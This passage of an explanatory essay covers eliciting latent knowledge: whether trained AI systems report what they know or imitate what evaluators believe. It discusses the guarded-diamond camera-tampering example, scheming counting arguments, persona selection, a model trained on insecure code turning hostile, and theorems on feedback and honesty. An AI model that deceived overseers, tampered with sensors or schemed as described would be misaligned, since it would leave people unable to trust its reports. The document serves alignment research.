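| No cat, working camera | Empty room | No cat | No cat |
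| No cat, hacked camera | Cat | No cat | Cat (99.8% sure) |

The person has reasoned correctly from what they expected and saw. More suspicion would help only a little, since someone who put the chance of a hack at 5 per cent would still be about 91 per cent sure there was a cat. The answer obtained through *c*\* is wrong because only the video passes from one world-model to the other, and the video does not show the hack.

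Training on working cameras covers only the first two rows, where both maps lead to the right answer. If the training data includes footage from hacked cameras and the labellers see only the video, they will write "cat", which favours *c*\*. Hacks may become more common once people use the answers to choose between plans. A hacked camera can make a place look safer than any real place could be, so a search for plans that look safe may well find one that hacks the camera.

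Christiano noticed that *c* could have an advantage if the scoring penalises uncertainty. In the first row, *c* leads to a certain answer and *c*\* to one that is 99.8 per cent sure. Under a logarithmic score this is worth about 0.003 bits per question, so some 350,000 such questions would cancel a 1,000-bit head start for *c*\*. But a third policy, which he calls InstrumentalAnswer, removes the advantage. Like BAD, it gives whatever answer it expects to score best, which here is the distribution *p* over human histories with the highest expected reward *r* according to *W*′:

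$$\text{InstrumentalAnswer}=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim W'}\,[\,r(p,\omega)\,].$$

In the example, this policy answers that there is certainly a cat in both the first and third rows. Christiano thought it would be about as simple to describe as HumanAnswer, though it might take somewhat more computation.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a similar failure in Conway's game, which is played on a grid of cells. People in the game see only how many live cells each large square contains. They recognise "still life", which does not change, "soup", which changes irregularly, and gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally. They settle a question by sending a glider across the grid, and they protect the glider with thick walls of still life. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup that keeps its cell count constant. The counts look normal, so a model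 that bases its answers on them reports that the wall is intact, although the adversary can now get through and deflect the glider.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed the problem further in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

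Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera, looks as good as one that stops the thief. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Because the photograph gets a good rating and training rewards good ratings, training may favour actions that help the thief.

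If the predictor correctly predicts the video after a theft, something in its computation probably represents the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. Developers would train the reporter on scenes that people fully understand and hope that it also answers honestly about other scenes.

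To study whether this would work, they suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables that specifies how probable each variable's values are, given the values of the variables with arrows into it. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human network has one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A "direct translator" is a reporter that works out the human variables from the predictor's variables, which corresponds to IntendedAnswer. A "human simulator" takes only the videos and actions from the predictor, then works out what a person would believe after seeing them, as HumanAnswer does.

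The direct translator and the human simulator also react differently to small changes. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a robber puts up a screen that shows a film of the diamond. The screen goes up faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers on the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone on each of the first nine attempts, but reports that it is there on the tenth. Researchers have proposed several penalties that exploit such differences.

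A human simulator can contain its own model of how people reason, so it does not need a predictor that already models them. Christiano and colleagues treat this as the more basic case. If developers stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people, simulating a person from scratch may still take fewer bits than translating. They expect a method that prevents the reporter from modelling people on its own to mostly work against reuse as well.

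"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" states the problem formally, starting with an ordinary model and the procedure that trains it. A solution must produce a model that performs about as well with a similar amount of computation and can also answer questions in natural language. This model must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. The paper has no definition of knowledge, so it relies on clear cases. In a clear case, the question is about something concrete whose effects people roughly understand, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Some feature of the model's computation also reliably tracks that fact, and this tracking improves the model's performance. If such a model answers that the diamond is safe after a theft, it has failed.

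They also want a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject a method if it fails in a single coherent case, even an unlikely one. Their examples therefore show how training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

### When human concepts leave something out

Even a correct translation loses information. If the AI's world-model represents bacteria and the human one has only the idea of being sick, *c* can convey that Alice is sick but not which bacteria she has. The course of her illness will then look partly random to people.

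Christiano's more worrying example is a plan that involves building tiny machines for which people have no concept. When the AI's description of the world is translated into human concepts, people seem to be in control. But the machines could easily overpower them, and computers built from the machines are steering the future. When people ask whether they are in control, or whether they are free to think things through, even IntendedAnswer may answer wrongly.

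He first expected this to be a severe problem, but later thought it was probably manageable unless something else went wrong first. People can wait to learn about the machines if they stay safe, keep thinking well and have an AI that preserves their options. To disrupt their thinking, the machines would have to change something that people do have concepts for. For instance, they might bias apparently random events in people's brains so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. If the AI can tell that the events favour paperclips, people can learn this without knowing how the machines work.

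The AI might represent the machines but look only a few weeks ahead, while the harm takes decades. Christiano replied that an AI able to cause or prevent such harm must be reasoning about long-term consequences in some way, and people could ask about those consequences directly. His argument assumes that the AI helping people is as capable as whatever is causing the harm.

Christiano and colleagues use the example of Bob, a man whose brain contains tiny machines, to show how much they expect from honest answers. When Alice asks Bob for a random number, the machines influence a neuron so that he says seven. The researchers accept "chance" as an explanation, since people would have explained the seven that way anyway. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris". An AI that explains this answer by what Bob learned at school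 is clearly wrong, because people have a concept of remembering and Bob did not remember anything.

Subtle manipulation can pass this test. Somebody who wants more paperclips might choose a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips, without anything looking wrong along the way. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the viewer with possible versions of the same person who saw other advertisements. If almost all of those versions reject a life of making paperclips, the actual viewer's conclusion is suspect.

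This comparison requires the AI to work out what would have happened otherwise, which Christiano and his co-authors admit may be an open problem. It would also go wrong if people slowly went mad in any atmosphere except the normal one, because most of the possible versions of a person would then be mad and the sane one would count as the exception. To avoid this mistake, the AI would have to recognise that people are adapted to normal air. Christiano's optimism about missing concepts therefore depends partly on a further method that they have only sketched.

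### Is the translation really longer?

Direct translation may stop being shorter than human simulation as the predictor grows. To say where the diamond is, a direct translator needs to specify only how the predictor represents a few concepts, while a human simulator needs the whole human world-model to answer even one question. But the human world-model stays the same size with a larger predictor, while the translation may get longer. If the predictor represents individual atoms, the translation has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious limit to how long the translation could become, though they conceded that their physical example was unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity.

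In another version of the Game of Life, the predictor tracks every cell, while people think in terms of a few kinds of object. The direct translator has to store the cell pattern for each kind. The human simulator stores only rules for how the objects behave, such as "moves diagonally", and these rules are expected to grow more slowly than the patterns.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five kinds of object, each filling a square *n* cells wide, and that the rules take 2,000 bits. Storing the patterns cell by cell takes 5*n*² bits. If the squares are 10 cells wide, the translator needs 500 bits, which is shorter than the rules. If they are 100 cells wide, it needs 50,000 bits, which is 25 times longer than the rules. The translator could still be short if a short rule generated the large patterns, because it could store that rule instead.

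Christiano's own comparison was more abstract. Both policies need *W*′ and the function Answer. The intended policy then needs *c*, while its rival needs *W*, which may cost less than usual because *W* and *W*′ describe the same world and should agree about ordinary situations. If *K* again stands for the length of the shortest description, the intended policy is longer when

$$K(c\mid W')>K(W\mid W',\ \text{agreement with } W').$$

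He thought this plausible because people may form their world-models by something like a search for simple models that predict well. *W* would then have a short description under a simplicity prior, but he saw no particular reason to expect the same of *c*.

More complicated observations could reverse the result, because the indirect map must describe how people get their evidence. AI assistants might design sensors so ingenious that describing them takes more than *c* bits. Christiano was unsure that this would work, because the assistants might run out of new kinds of sensor, or a short program might predict the readings without describing each device. He also found it strange that people would need new instruments to learn something the model already represents.

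He was not very confident that *c* is the longer of the two, and called the whole argument "kind of shaky". Since *W*′ and *c* together largely determine *W*, specifying *c* might be an efficient way to specify the human world-model, in which case it would save at least as many bits as it uses. The intended map might also be simpler if training had to select a map before specifying *P*, *O* and *O*′, which the indirect map needs. He wanted to check the argument against specific examples of *W*, *W*′ and *c*.

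How different the two world-models are in practice is an empirical question. Christiano and colleagues thought they were unlikely to split cleanly, with people thinking about solid objects and the AI about atoms. They worried more about messy differences that nobody has words for, and pointed out that researchers could recognise some of the computations inside large language models but could not recognise many others. They also thought these models might mostly use the same concepts as people, in which case *c* could be short.

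## The case that honest answering is what models learn by default

Many machine-learning researchers expect honest answers to come more easily than this, and in 2021 Christiano described the strategy they have in mind. Developers train a model to do some task, such as making money, and also train it to answer questions, using only those that people can answer reliably. Suppose the model buys a company's shares because it has inferred that the executives are discussing a merger. If someone asks about the purchase, the developers hope the model will mention both the merger and the talks. More generally, the model's answers should draw on whatever information it uses to do its task well.

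After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected some strategy to make capable models generalise this way. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. He disagreed with them mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem is hard.

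To optimists, the obvious common feature of reliable examples is that their answers are true. A model could also fit the examples by working out what a person would say, but that seems needlessly indirect. Astral Codex Ten presents the opposite intuition. If the examples contain no mistakes, they don't distinguish the truth from what the questioner thinks is true, so which one the model learns to give is arbitrary. Optimists therefore need a reason to think that training favours the truth.

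Even when every example is perfectly reliable, training can reward a model for learning about people, because a true answer can be worded in many ways and predicting which wording a person chose takes some understanding of how they think. When a commenter raised this, Christiano agreed that developers would have to do something clever, such as penalising only answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative.

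### The cost of working out what to say

A system that deceives people has to work out what is true and then decide what to say instead, while an honest system can report what it found. A commenter made this point when discussing *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024). A speed prior, which gives slow programs less weight, penalises the extra work, but the universal prior does not. The commenter accepted this as evidence for honesty but thought it might be extremely weak. Anyone worried about powerful AI already assumes that training has produced systems capable of planning and deception, so it doesn't help much that few networks have these abilities.

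A human simulator, by contrast, can answer without consulting the predictor's representation of what happened. It still has to work out what a person would conclude from the video, which the Alignment Research Center expects to take much of the computation a person would do. The direct translator can instead look up the answer among variables the predictor has already calculated. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered whether a penalty on computation time would favour the direct translator.

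But looking up the answer may take longer in a larger predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator needs a billion steps per question and the direct translator must look at one in every thousand of the predictor's variables. The direct translator is ten times faster than the human simulator when the predictor has 10¹¹ variables, because it takes 100 million steps, but ten times slower when the predictor has 10¹³ variables, because it takes 10 billion.

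The computation the human simulator needs may also grow, however, because some situations require much harder inference than others. The direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, and this advantage might grow with the predictor. But the advantage matters only if the training questions are hard enough to slow the simulator and the direct translator can still answer them. An encrypted message would not help, since neither could read it. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset would give the direct translator a lasting advantage, and they found this more hopeful than relying on description length.

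For language models, the comparison may favour the human simulator. Developers first train these models to predict what people write, so the models already work out what a person would say. Reporting a truth that nobody would write takes additional computation.

### One fact behind many speakers

Another argument for honesty starts from the variety of human mistakes. Suppose a thousand people write about whether a fire started on a Monday or a Tuesday, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting the day wrong. Recording every statement separately takes 1,000 bits. Recording the true day once, and then who got it wrong, takes about 470:

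$$1+1{,}000\,H(0.1)\approx 1+469=470.$$

Here *H*(0.1), about 0.469, is the average number of bits needed to record whether one person made a mistake. A program that represents the day of the fire saves 530 bits, and it saves more as more people write about the fire. Simplicity would then favour representing the truth even if all the data consists of what people say. The non-profit LawZero bases a training method on a related idea.

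Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from arithmetic in *The Persona Selection Model*. If a text contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution, a model has to be able to multiply to predict the rest. Once it has learned the method, it can predict the solutions of everyone who multiplies correctly.

But the same calculation applies to a shared error. If a newspaper printed the wrong day and all thousand people copied it, with the same rate of slips, recording the printed day once would save the same 530 bits. The program would then represent what the newspaper reported, and nothing in the people's statements would show that the report was wrong.

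If the model also has to predict the fire brigade's log and the timestamps on photographs, it can distinguish the real day from the misprint, because the real day explains more of the data. A good predictor would probably represent both the real day and the misprint. This supports the claim that models learn the truth about many things, but it doesn't follow that they report it. If asked to continue an ordinary article about the fire, the model would still do best by giving the newspaper's day.

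Optimists could extend the argument by supposing that a model stores the facts once and describes each speaker by how their beliefs differ from the facts. A speaker whose beliefs match the facts would then have the shortest description. This is plausible for mistakes that only some people make. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the model may need fewer bits to store the common belief and treat the few people who know better as exceptions.

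### Concepts that different minds might share

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that many human concepts are "natural abstractions", which would make the translation from a model's concepts into human ones short. Most details of an object don't affect anything far away from it, and a short summary can cover the ones that do. A driver needs to know the pressure in a tyre, for instance, but not the path of each air molecule. If different learners tend to find the same summaries, a good world-model of a garden will contain something close to the concept of a tree even if nobody has taught it the word.

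Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes a map *c* that connects the AI's world-model to the human one. Shared concepts would make this map shorter. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists arbitrarily severe mismatches between the two world-models as one of the features that make the problem particularly hard. If Wentworth is right, such mismatches should be rare.

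Christiano and colleagues were less sure that good predictions must use human concepts. An AI might predict the distant future of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. They also thought models might become harder to understand as they reached and surpassed human abilities. It would then be increasingly unclear whether a model was using words to explain its own beliefs or to predict what a person would say.

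Evidence from language models somewhat supports Wentworth's view. Marks and colleagues describe internal features that are active when people in the training text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Strengthening one of these features makes an AI assistant behave the same way. But Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may mostly find the features that are easiest to interpret. These models also learned from human writing, which already uses human concepts, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained on industrial sensors or genetic data.

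A short translation would not necessarily make honest answers more likely than imitation either, because "what people believe" is probably a natural abstraction too. A world-model that represents whether the diamond is in the vault may also represent whether the guard thinks it is there, and either could take few bits to specify. Shared concepts might remove most of the instrumental policy's advantage in length, but training would still reward the model for repeating any of the guard's mistakes that appear in the labels.

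Evan Hubinger, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), asked whether a world-model that includes people already contains most of the translation. He called the intended policy's way of producing an answer an "honest embedding", *f*₊, and the instrumental policy's a "mimicry embedding", *f*₋. On its own, *f*₊ is longer, but the world-model *W*′ has to represent how people use language, and *f*₊ may be able to reuse this. The two would then be about equally long once *W*′ is given:

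$$K(f_+\mid W')\approx K(f_-\mid W').$$

Hubinger thought this was "very plausibly" true but described two ways it could fail. If the world-model represents people as neurons, there may be no short way to find their knowledge of language. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, it may include their biases, and the shortest way to reuse the translation could also copy their mistakes. The supposedly honest embedding would then give the same wrong answers as the mimic. Even if the lengths are equal, developers need something else to make honesty more likely than imitation.

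### Does gradient descent count bits?

These comparisons of length matter only if training favours short programs. When Christiano proposed a remedy in 2021, a commenter objected that it made no sense to talk of gradient descent "spending bits". Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps, so it cannot jump to a short program far from the current weights.

Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) treats gradient descent as roughly a search for weights that fit the data without moving far from their starting values. This corresponds to a bell-shaped prior around the starting weights θ₀, under which a network with weights θ costs

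$$-\log_2 p(\theta)=\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2}+\text{constant}$$

bits, where σ sets how far each weight is likely to move. If σ is 0.1, changing one weight by 0.2 costs about 2.9 bits, while changing ten weights by 0.02 each costs only 0.3 bits in total. Many slight adjustments to what the network already does can therefore cost less than one large change, even if they take longer to describe. This answers the objection to counting bits, but the bits now measure distance from the starting weights, which may have little to do with the length of a program.

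Belrose and Pope criticise a related argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on scheming, observed that a schemer could have almost any goal, while a system that really wants what its developers want needs a fairly specific one. There therefore seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers, so one might expect training to produce a schemer.

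Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong, yet the trained network could add numbers it hadn't seen. Wider networks can represent even more bad functions but usually generalise better.

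Networks generalise even though they could fit their training data in ways that fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail in this way. These networks did hardly better than chance on new data, while a normally trained network with similar weights got 98.5 per cent right. Belrose and Pope conclude that one cannot treat every possible outcome as equally likely, and they estimate the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

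They also reject arguments from simplicity. If "simple" means short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, calling a hypothesis simple only restates that it is likely. If it means something else, researchers have to show that gradient descent favours that kind of simplicity. They suspect that many worries about scheming come from Christiano's speculation about agents in Solomonoff induction, which neural networks do not resemble. The criticism of simplicity arguments is also fair when applied to the 9,000-bit gap, which rests on intuitions about which description is shorter.

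Commenters replied that counting predicts good generalisation if one counts networks instead of functions. As Hubinger pointed out, many more weight settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Suppose a computer has 100 bits of memory. A 20-bit program leaves 80 bits free, so it appears in 2⁸⁰ possible memory states, while a 30-bit program appears in 2⁷⁰. The shorter program is 1,024 times as common, the same advantage a simplicity prior gives it. Another commenter objected that researchers had spent years finding ways to prevent overfitting, so its absence today doesn't show that it was never reasonable to expect.

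The general argument in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. People mostly disagree about what counts as a strong reason. Models generalise well, which shows that training strongly favours some of the functions that fit the data over others, so a useful count has to weight each function by how strongly training favours it.

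But these successes do not show that training is more likely to produce honesty than imitation. When researchers test an image classifier on new pictures, for example, the correct labels usually come from the same kind of people who labelled the training set. A network that predicts human labels would do as well on this test as one that reports what is in the picture. Predicting what people say also generalises well, unlike the arbitrary functions in the addition example.

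Belrose and Pope's more specific objections are also hard to apply to the human simulator. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour suddenly on subtle evidence that it has escaped supervision. A human simulator follows the same rule whether or not it is supervised. But a small change in input can sometimes reverse its answer, as when the thief's screen goes up just fast enough that no camera frame catches the movement, and this tendency might then favour the direct translator.

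Commenters also discussed an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The system learned to run to the right even when the coin was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this. To separate honesty from imitation in the same way, developers would need examples where people are wrong and the label is right, but they cannot easily produce these for facts nobody can check.

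### Choosing a character

The starting weights matter especially for language models because developers train these models in two phases. They first pre-train a model to predict a vast amount of text, then post-train it to respond helpfully in conversations. Marks and colleagues propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or "personas", and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit the general idea to earlier writers.

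On this view, every training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people. When other researchers changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, this broad change did not occur. Marks and colleagues explain that unrequested security holes suggest a malicious programmer, while requested ones suggest somebody following instructions.

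In versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become harmful in this way, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. This suggests that post-training had strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned.

If developers reward true answers, including unwelcome ones, the model may learn to simulate an honest character who also tells the truth when nobody can check. Marks and colleagues expect that training an assistant to falsely deny knowing its confidential instructions would make the character more willing to lie. They would instead train it to say that it can't disclose them.

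Selecting an existing character may also take far fewer bits than building a translation from nothing. If a pre-trained model assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance that the next speaker is an honest expert, selecting that speaker takes about 10 bits, compared with the 10,000 in Christiano's example. Marks and colleagues think deep learning probably favours such reuse, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs.

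However, an honest character reports only what it believes, and the model may represent facts that the character doesn't know. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to simulating Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know, so no character lies, even though the model could have answered as Alice.

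The same failure could occur in the guarded diamond example. The Assistant might be a conscientious security expert who watches the video, sees the diamond and sincerely reports that it is safe, while another part of the model represents the theft. This is a human simulator, and making the character more honest would not change its answer. If the training labels contain an expert's mistakes, character selection favours an honest expert who makes those mistakes over one who knows the truth.

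Optimists can reply that the Assistant doesn't have to be an ordinary person. Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, especially to teach traits that human characters rarely have. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that more descriptions of benign AI in pre-training made the later assistant more benign. A writer could invent an AI that reveals a theft nobody else in the story can detect, since the writer decides what happened. But the model would still have to connect this trait to its own representation of the real world. Otherwise, it might only learn to tell stories about surprising discoveries.

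Post-training may also change more than the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a task the model prefers and one it dislikes. In one version, the model gave the preferred outcome a probability of 88 per cent and the other 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, it systematically favoured its preferred task, while the pre-trained model typically gave each side about 50 per cent. The preference therefore affected the model's predictions of the user's words as well as the Assistant's. Honesty might also extend beyond the Assistant, but the experiment shows that post-training can make a model's predictions less accurate.

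Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the selected character explains, and they expect much more post-training to leave more room for goals that do not come from any character. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which reinforcement learning (training by reward) eventually uses more computing power than pre-training and distorts the earlier character. An Assistant that starts out honest could then drift towards whatever answers earn the most reward.

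## Whether feedback on answers can produce honesty

Developers mostly shape a model's answers by scoring them. If some way of scoring guaranteed the intended policy, it would matter much less which policy takes fewer bits to describe. Friedl and colleagues used their causal influence diagrams to study whether feedback can guarantee this. The weather reporter in their example must answer questions about sunshine, which no developer has measured.

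### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues draw one diagram of how the environment really works and another of how the AI system represents it. Let *Y* stand for whether the sun was shining, *o* for the measurements and *y* for the system's answer. The answer is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if no other answer is more probable according to the system's own diagram:

$$\Pr_{\text{system}}(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr_{\text{system}}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible answer }\hat y.$$

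If the system gives sunshine a 60 per cent probability, "sunny" is the honest answer even if the sky was overcast. This definition of honesty covers only best guesses, so answering "sunny" without qualification is as honest at 51 per cent as at 99. Friedl and colleagues note that questions asking for a probability would need a different definition.

They use football referees to illustrate two reasons an honest answer can be false. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When the linesmen wrongly report a player offside, he makes an honest but false call, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he ignores them because he believes they take bribes. He is honest too, but he gets calls wrong that he had the information to get right.

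A capable system with enough information has neither problem. Friedl and colleagues treat a system as a rule that assigns a policy to every "distributional shift", meaning a change in how some variables behave. For example, the weather reporter might learn that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If developers check its answers against a second station, its best policy is to ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. A system is "robustly capable" if its policy earns the highest possible expected score under every shift. Friedl and colleagues also prove a result for systems that only come close to this ideal.

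The result builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the co-authors. In almost all environments of a certain kind, a system that adapts well to every shift must have an accurate model of its environment. Let δ be the most expected score that the system ever loses compared with the best policy. If the measurements settle the answer completely, then

$$\Pr_{\text{system}}(Y=y_{\text{true}}\mid o)\ \ge\ 1-C\delta,$$

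where *C* is a constant that depends on the environment. Once *C*δ falls below one half, the true answer is always the system's best guess, so honest answers and true answers are the same. If *C* were 20, for instance, a δ below 0.025 would be enough.

The theorem makes a strong assumption that the measurements determine the answer. If the same weather report sometimes accompanies sunshine and sometimes cloud, even a perfectly capable system will give some honest answers that are false. The theorem also assumes that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves, and that the system's decisions affect its score directly instead of by changing the world. This last assumption suits a weather reporter better than a system that guards a diamond, whose actions change what happens in the vault. Friedl and colleagues cite later work that extends the underlying theorem to some of these cases.

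Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the system cannot be sure of the truth. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call a referee makes, and he earns a reward for each correct one. He does best by calling whatever he thinks most likely. The same reasoning applies to training by feedback, but it depends on a reviewer who always knows the answer.

### Mistakes a system can learn

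To represent fallible feedback, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator forms a best guess *E* about the right answer, and the system scores 1 if its answer matches *E* and 0 otherwise. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for a system that always answers *E*. This generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator could be an automated test.

Suppose the weather reporter's developers guess at sunshine from the temperature alone. On a cold, dry, still day, the system's model might give an 80 per cent probability of sunshine and a 90 per cent probability that the developers will accept only "not sunny". The honest answer, "sunny", then has an expected score of 0.1, while "not sunny" has an expected score of 0.9. Friedl and colleagues call this a "learnable mistake", because the system can predict from its observations that the developers' answer will differ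 from the truth.

They prove that if training includes a learnable mistake, every robustly capable system is dishonest. Repeating the evaluator's mistake earns the highest score, so a robustly capable system repeats it, even though its model is accurate enough to assign a different answer a higher probability. In the earlier calculation with hidden chairs, wrong labels gradually outweighed a preference for the intended policy. Here a single predictable mistake is enough, because a robustly capable system always earns the highest score. The proof covers only training conditions, however. A system that repeated the evaluator's known mistakes and answered honestly everywhere else would earn the same score.

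### Perfect feedback

The main theorem concerns developers who make no mistakes during training. Suppose they train the weather reporter only on summer reports, and they always guess correctly whether a summer day is sunny. They would mistake bright, frosty winter days for overcast ones, but the training data contains no winter reports.

Two goals fit this training equally well. A system could aim to give the most probable true answer, or it could aim to match the evaluator. On every summer report, both goals recommend the same answer:

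$$\arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid o)=\arg\max_y \Pr(E=y\mid o).$$

A system that aims to match the evaluator all year round gets a perfect score in training because the evaluator is always right in summer. Asked about a bright, frosty day, it answers "not sunny", although its own model represents the sun as shining. A training strategy that may return any system with a perfect score may return this one, so the strategy cannot guarantee honesty.

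Friedl and colleagues give a similar example with software. Developers train a system to predict whether code is correct, using an engineer's labels, all of which happen to be right. They then show the system code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. The training does not determine whether the system will call this code faulty or, as the engineer would, correct.

The theorem doesn't give the probability of either outcome. The honest system also gets a perfect score, so training may return that one instead. A strategy that produced an honest system in 999 of 1,000 runs would fail to guarantee honesty, and so would a strategy that produced one in only 1 of 1,000. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a trained system would want to know which kind of strategy had produced it.

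The theorem also depends on the condition that training "may return any system with a perfect score". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy "indifferent" between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. In their abstract, they state the result more broadly, saying that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest system with certainty, even if the feedback is perfect. But a training procedure that scores only behaviour can still tend to find one of two systems that score equally well. If developers could show that their procedure always finds the honest one, the theorem would not apply to it. Nobody has shown this for any procedure in use, so the broader statement describes what developers can guarantee now, which could change as they learn more.

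The formalism cannot represent such tendencies directly. It defines a system by its behaviour under every shift, which leaves out the length of its program, its speed and its intermediate computations. The theorem and the argument about description length therefore have no bearing on each other.

In other respects the assumptions favour the developers. The developers and the system share a single set of variables, which rules out cases involving machines that people have no concept of. Every question refers unambiguously to one variable, and the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. The guarantee fails even under these conditions, which makes the result more convincing.

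Economists have found ways to make people reveal private information, but Friedl and colleagues explain why borrowing them does not solve the problem of training a system to be honest. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is really worth to them. The auction relies on bidders already having fixed goals and on the winner getting the object. Developers want training to shape a system's goals so that it answers honestly later, when nobody is scoring it. The rules that reward forecasters for reporting their real probabilities require someone to find out what happened.

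Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest basing feedback on tools that read a model's internal states, and studying how honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones. The theorem also would not apply if the evaluator never made a mistake under any conditions, because matching the evaluator would then always mean telling the truth. Nobody can achieve this for every question, but better checking can reduce the number of questions on which the two goals differ.

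### Amplification

Iterated amplification extends what people can check by giving them assistants. Developers train the first assistant to answer questions as a person would. A person then splits each harder question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the assistant, and combines the answers. Developers train the next assistant to produce the combined answers directly, then repeat the process with that assistant.

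The work behind each answer can grow quickly. If a person asks ten smaller questions each time, the second assistant imitates 11 units of human work, one from the person and ten from the first assistant. The third imitates 111 units, and the sixth 111,111. In practice each assistant would imitate this work imperfectly, and errors could build up over the rounds.

Christiano considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy available in 2020. He thought it dealt with some of the most obvious gaps between people and the systems they train, such as differences in speed, size and experience. For example, a person who could never read a million pages of records might still supervise a system that had read them, if assistants read the pages and reported what mattered.

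He nevertheless expected amplification to miss some of the intuitions that a model forms by trial and error. The weather reporter might have learned that a certain irregular pattern in the wind and temperature usually means sunshine. The evidence for this could be spread across thousands of weights that training adjusted to improve the reporter's predictions. No series of smaller questions would lead a person to the same conclusion, so the combined answers would not contain it and the next assistant would not learn it.

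Christiano had a few other ideas for using models to check each other. One was to have an earlier version of a model help check the next. Another was to train two models that cannot communicate but have to agree on a consistent story, in the hope that the truth would be the easiest thing to agree on. He thought the second idea was pretty unlikely to work. One reason to doubt it is that two models would also agree if they both predicted what a person would say.

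### Debate

Debate trains AI systems by rewarding whichever one convinces the human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a large software change. One system writes the change and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The writer traces the calculation step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a software library. When the writer cites the library's documentation, the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

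If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument is six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom, and the judge has to examine only one of them. This works if the debater who is right can always find a false claim in the other's argument.

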